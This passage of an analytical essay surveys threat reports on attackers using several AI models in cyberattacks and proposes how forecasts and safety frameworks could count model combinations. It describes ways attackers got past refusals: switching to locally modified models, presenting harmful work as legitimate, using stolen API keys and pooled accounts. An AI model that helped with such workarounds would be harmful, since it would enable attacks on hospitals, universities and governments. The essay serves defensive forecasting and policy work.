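Experts have an advantage because they can often recognise a bad answer. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models and human experts to predict the results of scientific experiments. Unlike the models' stated confidence, the experts' confidence tracked whether they were right. The models were also more accurate on questions the experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict. Experts can therefore often tell which problems a model is likely to get wrong, but this doesn't show that they could tell which of two models would do better.

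Skilled users also seem to check more where it matters. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request required more expertise. We can't tell from the messages how many errors they caught. The consultants' experiment also showed that experience in a job doesn't guarantee good judgement about AI.

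Training in reasoning may help more than training in prompts. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* describes an experiment with more than 1,000 students in which access to ChatGPT and a course in causal reasoning improved their work in complementary ways. The prompting overview given to consultants had no such benefit on the brand strategy case. The students' assignment was very different, so this is only weak evidence that people can learn to judge a model's output.

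### How the gap should vary with skill

Novices are likely to fall furthest short of the composite frontier. The computer trial suggests that they can do worse than even a single model working alone. A second model probably helps them little unless they can quickly tell which answer is right.

Less skilled people can still gain the most from having AI at all. On the consultants' product assignment, those in the bottom half of the starting assessment improved by 31% and those in the top half by 11%. But they were using one model on work it did well. The benefit of combining models should go mainly to people who know enough to judge the output at each step but not enough to do every step themselves. Experts in neighbouring fields are a good example, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines. An expert in the whole project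 should come closest to the composite frontier but has the least need for it.

This pattern is an inference from separate studies, since none of these trials had novices and experts choose among the same models for the same steps. In the laboratory trial, earlier experience with biology or language models made no clear difference to how much the models helped. That is weak evidence against the pattern, because all participants were novices and the researchers could examine only one task.

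The gap depends on the kind of project as well as the person. It should be smaller for cyberattacks than for laboratory work, because software tests can show immediately whether a step has worked, which lets a novice try each model and keep the result that passes. The gap also shrinks as models improve, because a novice who can give a whole project to one capable model doesn't have to choose a model for each step.

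## Do real attackers combine models, and why?

Investigators have documented hackers' use of AI better than most other kinds of AI misuse. Threat reports from AI companies and security firms show that some attackers use several companies' models, but they contain very little evidence of anyone giving each step to the model that does it best.

### What investigators have seen

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a growing number of banned users who "appeared to be using multiple AI models", and gives three examples. An influence operation, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use with other models. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to help with malware and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or access) and looked into automating more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, though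 OpenAI could not confirm that they went ahead. In the third example, Anthropic caught an influence operator using Claude after OpenAI had shut down the operator's accounts in 2024.

None of these examples clearly shows two language models used together on one task. The influence operator may have moved to Claude because of OpenAI's ban, the DeepSeek plan may never have been carried out, and a video generator does a different kind of work from a chatbot. OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks since February 2024 but did not say how many used several models.

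According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*, the people OpenAI caught typically planned with ChatGPT and then carried out their plans with other models. OpenAI could see only what happened on its own service. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, told reporters that when people use several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how they use any one of them.

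OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one model, and says such people may use different models at different points in one operation. A composite frontier requires dividing work between models in this way, but the announcement doesn't explain how the operator chose between them. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reports that a single hacker used two companies' chatbots against the same set of targets.

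Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a more deliberate use of several models. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist hacker used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacker's software managed several AI agents, whose jobs included vetting findings from different models. This is closer to having several models attempt the same step than to giving each step to one specialist model.

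Three investigations from the autumn of 2026 are more detailed, because the investigators could examine attackers' own systems instead of one company's records. The security firm CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups active between May and August. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of WIRED's article on the study, names the models that two of the groups used. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a system of 12 AI agents that one person in Taiwan built to attack hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers a system Google's analysts call exploit_agent.

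| Case | Models | How the work was divided |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish- and English-speaking group | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | One agent directed, another executed |
| Chinese-speaking group | Mainly Claude Opus 4.8, also Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat | Not reported |
| BOSSAI | Commercial models and local models | Commercial models built the infrastructure, local models did the attacking |
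| exploit_agent | Several frontier models and local models | Not reported |

The Spanish- and English-speaking group compromised at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina. A Claude agent called the "Supervisor" chose the steps of an attack, and an "Executor" agent carried them out. A composite needs this kind of integration, though Bot Mutiny doesn't identify the model behind the Executor. However, the group didn't use the best model it could find at every step. CrowdStrike's researchers found that, in almost all cases, the four groups used older versions instead of frontier models. Someone assembling a composite frontier would choose an older version only if the newer one was no better at the step or was unavailable.

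*Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that two of CrowdStrike's four groups broke into many organisations even though they had only simple software around their models.

The operator in the BOSSAI case divided the work between models because some of them refused parts of it. Commercial models helped to build the system but repeatedly refused to look for weaknesses in targets or exploit them, and Chinese open-source models refused too. The operator then turned to models that ran on local hardware and had been modified not to refuse. Acronis found that these models were less effective and short of computing power, and that their many mistakes made the operator's work harder. The system still broke into universities and emergency services and stole medical data. But weaker models did the hardest steps, whereas the composite frontier assumes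 that the best model does each step.

Google's case may be the most important for forecasters. Its analysts found exploit_agent, a system connected to several leading models and several local ones, on an exposed server. The system turned newly published security fixes into attacks on the software they were meant to protect. The analysts believe no person was involved at any stage of the intrusion (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Only two months earlier, Google had seen no fully autonomous attack systems in use against real targets (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Neither article identifies which model did which part. The models might have specialised, taken turns as each account reached its limit, or served as backups for one another. Attackers therefore have working software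 that could run a composite, but it is unclear whether anyone has used it that way.

### Where in an attack people use AI

The largest public dataset on AI-assisted hacking covers only Claude. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, and sorts 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods that also underlies SaferAI's risk model.

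Together, the 832 accounts used AI for all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, but mostly for preparation. 560 accounts (67.3%) used Claude to help develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Four tactics used mainly in the later stages of an attack made up 8.7% of all observed actions.

Anthropic sees only what people ask of Claude, so its data can't show whether attackers switched to another model for the later stages. They may instead have done that work by hand or with ordinary hacking tools, or been banned before getting that far, and many may never have attacked anyone.

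The median account used Claude for 16 different techniques, which is some evidence against attackers dividing their work finely among models. If they commonly switched models for each kind of task, a typical account should show a narrower range. The wide range would also fit attackers who had a favourite tool and saw no reason to change it.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The only operation they describe as reaching 100 was a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic had disrupted and reported in November 2025. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. It differed from those accounts in the software around the model, which linked the stages so that Claude could search for targets, break in, move through the network and gather data with little human direction. A person still directed the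 final removal of the data.

In this case, one company's model covered most of a threat chain once the attackers had built the right software. The example supports basing forecasts on the best single model with good scaffolding rather than on a combination of specialist models. However, it is only one operation, and the score is partly circular because it awards points for the model's contribution to the harm and for interfaces that make automation easier.

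Attackers are also using AI at later stages of an attack. Between the first and second halves of the year, their use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while their use of it for phishing fell by 8.6%. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56%, although Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the increase. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) argues that the software linking the stages will become a more lasting sign of dangerous attackers than the techniques they choose.

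Such software could make combining models less useful, because it lets one model do more of the chain and leaves fewer gaps for a second to fill. It could also make combining them easier, because it keeps the notes and files that a new model would need, which should reduce what is lost in a handoff. According to Anthropic, free attack frameworks now offer much of the linking software that the 2025 espionage group had to build, so this ability is no longer limited to skilled teams.

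### Why attackers use more than one model

Threat reports are much better at describing what attackers did than at explaining why. Attackers might combine models because the models differ in safeguards, access or cost, because of habit, or because one model is better at a particular step. The evidence is strongest for safeguards and access, and weakest for skill.

The BOSSAI operator is the clearest example of someone switching models because of safeguards, since the records contain the refusals and what the operator did next. Bot Mutiny reports that the groups in CrowdStrike's study also used several models to take advantage of differences in safeguards. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told WIRED that protections vary even between one company's models. *DeepSeek Became the Attack Engine Because It Had the Fewest Guardrails* (Callahan, 2026) describes a hacker who tried Claude, Codex and several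 other tools before settling on one. The outlet appears to publish machine-written articles, so its account of research by the security group Unit 42 deserves less weight. If the account is accurate, it shows that differences in safeguards can lead a person to one permissive model rather than a combination.

Safeguards can't be the whole explanation, because an attacker who meets a refusal can sometimes still get the same model to help, and so has less need of another. The four groups in CrowdStrike's study often got a model to help by presenting the work as legitimate. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of records that hackers had accidentally left online, found no extensive or sophisticated evasion techniques. The records came from people using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers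 of all skill levels relied mostly on closed models, whose developers control access.

Attackers' choice of model often depends on what they can access. Software connects to a commercial model with an API key, a kind of password that charges the use to its owner, and Anthropic describes a criminal market in stolen keys. Members of one extortion group found a victim's keys and began using them for their own work, one of them for about three weeks. Another criminal stole keys for several companies' models from a single AI business. A thief can get access to several models this way without having compared them.

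Some buyers don't know which model they are using. One group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The security company ThreatDown (2026) reports that most products sold as "criminal AI" are mainstream models in disguise, resold access to them, or frauds that provide nothing. Criminal models trained from scratch are very rare. A person who pays for two criminal brands may therefore be using the same model for both, and a forecaster who counted brands would overestimate how many different models attackers have.

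Bans give attackers another reason to keep several models available, mainly as backups in case they lose access to one. The Chinese-speaking group in CrowdStrike's study reached Claude through an intermediary and had other AI tools ready as fallbacks. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* reports that attackers also pool accounts and automate registration to get around restrictions.

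Geller quotes CrowdStrike's conclusion that the main barrier to a larger AI-run campaign is the token budget, or how much model use the attackers can pay for, rather than engineering difficulty. Meyers noted that legitimate users also give older models as much work as possible as costs rise. Saving money would explain why the Argentine healthcare attackers included Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than Opus, but differences in safeguards might also explain it. Attackers who use stolen keys have less reason to save money, because someone else pays the bill.

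Habit is probably a common reason for choosing a model, but it is almost impossible to detect. A person who plans in ChatGPT because they already use it every day leaves the same record as one who tested five models and found ChatGPT the best planner. OpenAI found that the people it banned were mostly adding AI to their existing ways of working instead of designing new ones around it, which fits habit better than a careful search for the best model at each step.

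There are some signs that attackers care how skilled a model is. The influence operation that wrote video prompts in ChatGPT matched each model to a kind of output, and the activist hacker who compared findings from different models presumably expected them to notice different things. One criminal in Anthropic's report tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and failed every time. So at least some attackers want the strongest model and use weaker ones because they have to.

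But none of these cases shows an attacker comparing models to pick the best one for each step, which is different from wanting the strongest model overall. Nearly all the misuse in Anthropic's report involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company's stronger Fable and Mythos models appeared in only one case, which concerned illicit copying of a model's abilities. The cases are evidence against the full composite as a description of how attackers behave today. Most attackers seem to use whatever available, affordable model will comply.

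### When the willing model is the weaker one

A combination can still be dangerous without reaching the composite frontier. In the earlier example of three equally good models and a four-step chain, suppose that all three refuse to help with steps 3 and 4, and that the person also has a local model that never refuses but succeeds only 40% of the time at any step. The best available plan uses Model A for step 1, Model B for step 2 and the local model for the rest:

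chance of success = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 13.0%

| Arrangement (ignoring handoff losses) | Chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|
| Local model alone | 2.6% |
| Combination forced by refusals | 13.0% |
| One of the three models, without refusals | 30.2% |
| Full composite, without refusals | 58.3% |

The refusals leave this person able to do far less than even one unrestricted model could. But the combination is still five times as likely to succeed as the local model alone, and all of that increase comes from Models A and B helping with steps other than the two they refuse. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows more generally that a combination of models can enable misuse that none of them enables alone.

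Both this example and the BOSSAI case suggest that when safeguards stop someone, the relevant score at each step is the highest among the models that will do the step for that person, rather than the highest among all models.

### Who gets caught and what gets counted

Threat reports cover only attackers who get caught, and several of the best cases came to light because the attackers were careless. All four of CrowdStrike's groups left their systems open on the web, Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, and the hackers in the Cisco Talos study exposed their own records. A team careful enough to test models step by step is probably also careful enough to secure its server. Such a team would come closest to the composite frontier, and investigators would be least likely to find it.

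The one-company view causes a different error, which hides combinations even when the people behind them are caught. Suppose 100 operations each use one company's model and another 100 each use models from two companies. Each company catches 20% of the operations on its service, independently of the other, and they recognise a two-company operation only if both catch it and share what they found. The companies would catch 20 of the single-company operations and 36 of the two-company ones, but would recognise only 4 of those 36 as combinations. Combinations would seem to make up 4 of the 56 operations caught, or 7%, when they are half of all operations.

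The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because a user's requests sometimes mention another model, as the DeepSeek plan did. But OpenAI could link the influence operator it had banned to the one Anthropic had banned only because both companies published what they had found. None of these reports estimates what share of operations use several models, so OpenAI's statement that the practice is increasing has no baseline. Part of the apparent increase could come from investigators starting to look for it.

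The published cases are also unrepresentative. Anthropic describes its examples as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse, and a 12-agent system makes a more interesting report than a person pasting questions into one chatbot. Security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have a reason to choose striking examples. This selection probably makes elaborate combinations look more common than they are, while the one-company view makes all combinations look rarer, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

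All the multi-model cases here are cyberattacks or influence operations, in which switching models is easy and a failed attempt rarely ends the project. Someone attempting a biological project might have a stronger reason to look for the best model at each stage, since a mistake could waste weeks of work, but might also be more reluctant to reveal the project to several companies. These cases don't show which would matter more.

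## How should forecasts and safety thresholds count a combination of models?

In published cases, attackers use several models but rarely give each step to the best one. Few people therefore seem to be doing yet what a forecast for the composite frontier describes, but forecasting only when the best single model will reach a threshold would miss the danger if they started. Forecasters can avoid choosing by reporting both dates, plus a third that allows for losses in handoffs between models.

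### A forecast with three dates

The forecaster should fix the chain and the hazard threshold before looking at any scores, because steps can easily be defined to favour one answer. The chain should include only steps whose failure would stop the project. The threshold should specify a success rate, a number of attempts, a time limit and a budget. It should also describe the user, including their skill, the models they can access and whether safeguards stop them.

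The forecaster then gives every model the same test for each step, with the same tools, token limit and starting files. To avoid selection bias, the forecaster uses one set of tasks to pick the best model for each step and another set to score it.

Next, the forecaster converts the scores into a chance of completing the chain and projects that chance forward. Murray and colleagues designed their risk models so that a forecaster can enter new scores as they arrive. Their specialists disagreed more about the effect of AI systems that could solve harder benchmark tasks, so a projection far beyond current scores needs a wide margin of error.

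The result is three dates:

- The **single-model date** is when one model first meets the threshold on the whole chain.
- The **composite date** is when the highest scores at each step first meet it together, with nothing lost in handoffs.
- The **friction date** is when the best plan for dividing the work first meets it, after multiplying by the retention rate, h, for each handoff.

The friction date can't be later than the single-model date, because one possible plan is to use a single model throughout, which involves no handoffs. It also can't be earlier than the composite date, because handoffs can only lower the chance of success in this calculation. Both limits assume that all three dates use the same step scores and number of attempts.

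### An invented example

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 three models have these chances of completing each step. All the numbers and dates are invented.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 13% |
| Model B | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 13% |
| Model C | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 13% |
| Composite frontier | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 43% |

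If the threshold is a 50% chance of completing the chain and every failure rate halves every six months, the composite date is mid-February 2027 and the single-model date is mid-August. The friction date depends on h.

| Retention rate (h) | Friction date | Lead over the single-model date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | mid-February | 6 months |
| 0.95 | mid-April | 4 months |
| 0.90 | mid-July | 5 weeks |
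| 0.80 | mid-August | none |

In this example, combining models gives no lead if h is below about 0.86. The coding experiments implied values of h between 0.81 and 0.95, so with current evidence the friction date could fall between mid-April and mid-August. Better measurements of h would narrow this forecast more than better measurements of the models' scores.

Like the earlier three-model example, this one makes the composite look better than it usually would, so the six-month gap between the composite and single-model dates is longer than the lead-time formula typically gives.

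### What would show each date to be wrong

The single-model date is the easiest to check. It is too late if a model completes the chain earlier, perhaps because someone built better software around the model, and too early if no model has succeeded under the stated conditions by that date.

To check the friction date, testers have to run the planned combination on the whole chain and let the models work from each other's files. They also need to run the best single model with the same software and number of attempts. Otherwise, they might credit the combination with a gain that came from the software.

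Nobody can observe the composite date directly, because it assumes that models hand work to each other without loss, which never happens in practice. Testers can still check the step scores used to calculate it by repeating the tests on new tasks. If the leading models' scores fall, the original date was too early.

A single model might also complete the whole chain before the composite date. The composite date should be no later than the single-model date, so this would mean that the step tests were misleading. The tests might have been harder than the real steps, or success at one step might have made success at the next more likely, in which case multiplying the success rates would have given too low an estimate for the whole chain.

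### Wording a forecast question

Consider the question "Will an AI system complete this chain before 2028?" If only a combination of two companies' models succeeds, one forecaster will call the pair a system and another will not. It is better to ask two questions:

1. Before 1 January 2028, will any single model complete the chain in at least half of its attempts?
2. Before 1 January 2028, will any single model or combination of models do so?

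A success on the first question is also a success on the second, so a forecaster must give the second at least as high a probability as the first. The difference between the two probabilities is the probability that, by the deadline, a combination has passed but no single model has. A forecaster who answers 40% and 55% puts that probability at 15%.

Both questions require a definition of a single model. A workable definition is one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training produces. Several copies still count as one model. The model may use ordinary software but not call another language model. A product that sends requests to different models under one name would count as a combination.

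The forecaster also has to decide how the question resolves if nobody runs the test. Testers seldom try combinations, so cancelling the question is fairer than resolving it to "no" by default, which would make untested combinations look weak. The forecaster should also specify whether the test date or the date the models became available counts, in case testers run the test after the deadline using models that were available before it.

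Luck can produce a false "yes". If passing means succeeding in at least half of the attempts, a combination with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of passing a test of 10 attempts. If testers try 20 such combinations, and their results are independent, at least one is almost certain to pass. The question should therefore require the winning combination to pass again in new attempts. With 40 new attempts, a combination with a 40% success rate has about a 13% chance of passing.

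Other forecasting questions depend on whether a company announces that its model has crossed a threshold. These resolve clearly, as one did when OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, named Astra as the company's first model at its Critical level for cybersecurity. But a combination of two companies' models could never trigger such an announcement.

### What current safety frameworks count

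Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. Under earlier versions, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. The first version committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

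None of Anthropic's thresholds covers a combination of different companies' models. The closest is the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic's own models could cross together. Anthropic would consider it met if its "models", in the plural, could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the absolute risk from its own models, meaning the risk left after safeguards. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks from other companies' models, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

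Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, words most of its thresholds in terms of "the model". A section on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, lets the company adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting these rules, but the company still used the existing threshold for Astra two weeks later.

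Google's 2026 framework also sets thresholds for a single model and allows comparison with models that are already public. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, likewise places its safety duties on the company that provides a model.

All three companies thus allow for a rival's model making their own release less important, because people could use the rival's model as a substitute. None of their thresholds covers the case where a rival's model makes the release more dangerous because people could use the two together, as complements.

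Suppose the public models have a 90% chance of success at each of the first three steps of a chain, but only a 10% chance at the fourth. A new specialist model has a 90% chance at the fourth step and a 10% chance at each of the others.

| Models available | Chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 0.09% |
| Public models alone | 7.3% |
| Public models and specialist | 65.6% |

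Releasing the specialist would raise the chance of success ninefold, even though it would look almost harmless when tested alone. It would look even safer when compared with the public models, which do far better on the whole chain.

The choice of baseline can hide this effect too. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A fixed baseline prevents a company from excusing a dangerous model by pointing to its rivals' latest releases. But the specialist would add little to old tools that can't do the first three steps either.

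OpenAI's existing High threshold for cybersecurity might cover the specialist, since it applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model that supplied the one missing step arguably does this, even if other models did the rest. But OpenAI's examples, such as automating an attack from start to finish, suggest that it had more complete systems in mind.

Lawmakers may have copied the focus on single models from company frameworks. According to GovAI, these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

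### Who answers for a combination?

On one view, a developer can answer only for its own model, because it controls that model's training and safeguards and can't inspect or change anyone else's. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes the related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

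Every developer could keep its promises while a combination of their models crossed the safety threshold, and nobody would be responsible for what the models could do together.

Defenders of this view can reply that developers can't meet a duty to rule out every combination, because they can't test a rival's secret model. That doesn't excuse them from testing a new model together with those already on public sale. Defenders can also reply that a model that refuses a decisive step protects against every combination that needs it for that step. This reply is weaker, because it works only if the step looks dangerous. A model may have no reason to refuse an ordinary programming or data analysis task, even if doing so completes someone else's harmful project.

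A rival approach is to judge each release by what it adds to the models people already have. This would flag the specialist, which adds 58 percentage points, but not a model that only duplicates what anyone can download.

Its main weakness is that small additions accumulate. If each of ten releases adds 4 points to a novice's chance of success, that chance rises from 10% to 50% without any single release looking serious. The order of release also affects which developer gets the blame. In the earlier example of three equally good models with a 30.2% chance each, adding Model B to Model A raises the chance to 51.8%, so B's developer crosses the 50% threshold. Adding Model C then raises it to 58.3%. But if B and C are already public, the chance is above 50% before A is released, and A adds only 6.5 points.

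A regulator could address the accumulation with two baselines. One would stay fixed at a past year, to show the total increase, and the other would include all current models, to show what a new release adds. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by promising in its policy to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is limited. The effect of release order is harder to remove. It may be tolerable when deciding whether to allow the next release, because that decision depends on what the release would change, but release order is a poor basis for assigning blame afterwards.

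### Is a rising general floor a better warning?

Morris and colleagues offer a reason to worry less about isolated peaks. They argue that complex catastrophic acts rarely depend on one narrow skill and instead require someone to integrate reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field. They therefore recommend watching a model's general floor, the baseline of ability below its peaks. A rising, smoother floor may be a sign that a model is becoming able to carry out complex plans. It also makes new peaks more likely, in their view, because specialised skills develop more easily on a stronger base. (They write that these are their own opinions and not Google DeepMind's policy.)

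The hacking tests fit this argument, since some models did well on short exercises but stalled in long attacks. OpenAI tracks a similar ability, which it calls Long-range Autonomy, to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. This is a research category, meaning OpenAI has not yet set High and Critical thresholds for it.

However, the skills can be spread across several models. The specialist in the example has a very low floor but still completes the chain, because other models do the remaining steps and a person or a general model coordinates the project. Morris and colleagues recognise part of this problem, since they recommend tracking peaks as well as the floor.

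Supporters of the floor can answer that a person or a model has to integrate the work. If no person involved can manage the project, it will fail until some model's floor is high enough to manage it. The relevant floor is then that of the managing model, and the specialist models need only their peaks. The floor is therefore most useful for forecasting what novices can do, because they depend on a model to manage the project. Skilled users can manage it themselves, so for them a new peak at the missing step is the more important warning.

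A rising floor also brings the single-model date closer, because the model gets better at the steps it does worst. If the peaks stay the same, the lead from combining models shrinks. A forecaster who sees the best model's floor rising quickly should therefore expect the three dates to move closer together.

### Who could test combinations?

Developers can buy access to their rivals' public models, but usually only with safeguards on. Government institutes are better placed to test models together, since AISI and CAISI have already tested American companies' models with safeguards off. They would need permission to let one company's model continue from another's work, and a secure place to run the tests.

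Independent evaluators tend to work inside one company at a time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models in a secure environment on the company's premises. It would be awkward to bring a competitor's unreleased model there. In its policy, Anthropic favours third parties that would oversee all the relevant frontier developers. Such a third party could routinely test combinations of models, but Anthropic doesn't ask for this in the policy.

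Six models can be assigned to ten steps in more than 60 million ways, but testers could narrow these down with 330 tests. Sixty would test each model at each step. The other 270 would measure h for each ordered pair of models at each of the nine points where one model can hand work to another. Testers could then use the results to calculate which plans are most promising and run only those from start to finish. These full runs are essential because a test of a single handoff would miss errors that appear only later in the chain.

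For this to work, testers would have to share each model's result on each task, the files it left behind, its token limit and tools, and a record of refusals, not just average scores. Morris and colleagues point out that the field now relies on a patchwork of benchmarks and safety documents with no common standard, which makes even simple comparisons between models difficult.

They would like developers to publish capability profiles so that people, and even AI agents, can choose the right model for a task. This is sensible for ordinary work, but an attacker could use the same table to choose a model for each step of a threat chain. Testers could publish the three dates and keep confidential which model was assigned to each step.

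### The cost of a false alarm

A composite date that is too early can be expensive. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development when a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. If regulators tied such measures to an inflated composite, companies would pay for them before the danger existed and might take the next warning less seriously.

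Suppose h is 0.9 in the invented forecast, so the real danger begins in mid-July. A government that restricts models at the composite date imposes about five months of unnecessary restrictions, while one that waits for the single-model date leaves people unprotected for about five weeks. Acting early is better only if a month without protection does more than about four times the damage of a month of unnecessary restrictions. The damage might be far greater than that for a pandemic, but it probably wouldn't be that high for ordinary fraud.

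A threshold also doesn't account for how many people can use the combination. Murray and colleagues criticise current practice for measuring capability without estimating harm, which depends partly on the number of attackers. Suppose 100 groups each make one attempt on the composite date in mid-February, and only five can combine models perfectly. Those five each have a 50% chance of success, and the other 95 each have about a 20% chance with one model. The expected number of successes is about 22, compared with about 20 if nobody combined models. By the single-model date, all 100 groups have at least a 50% chance, so the expected number is at least 50.

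For a crime that many people attempt, the large change therefore comes at the single-model date, with only a small one at the composite date. The composite date matters more when a single success would be catastrophic and a single model has almost no chance of achieving it. Even then, the first response can be one that takes few resources and is easy to reverse, such as testing the combination from start to finish, fixing known weaknesses in likely targets or preparing stronger safeguards. Halting development or withdrawing a model should require better evidence, such as a successful test of the combination with real handoffs.
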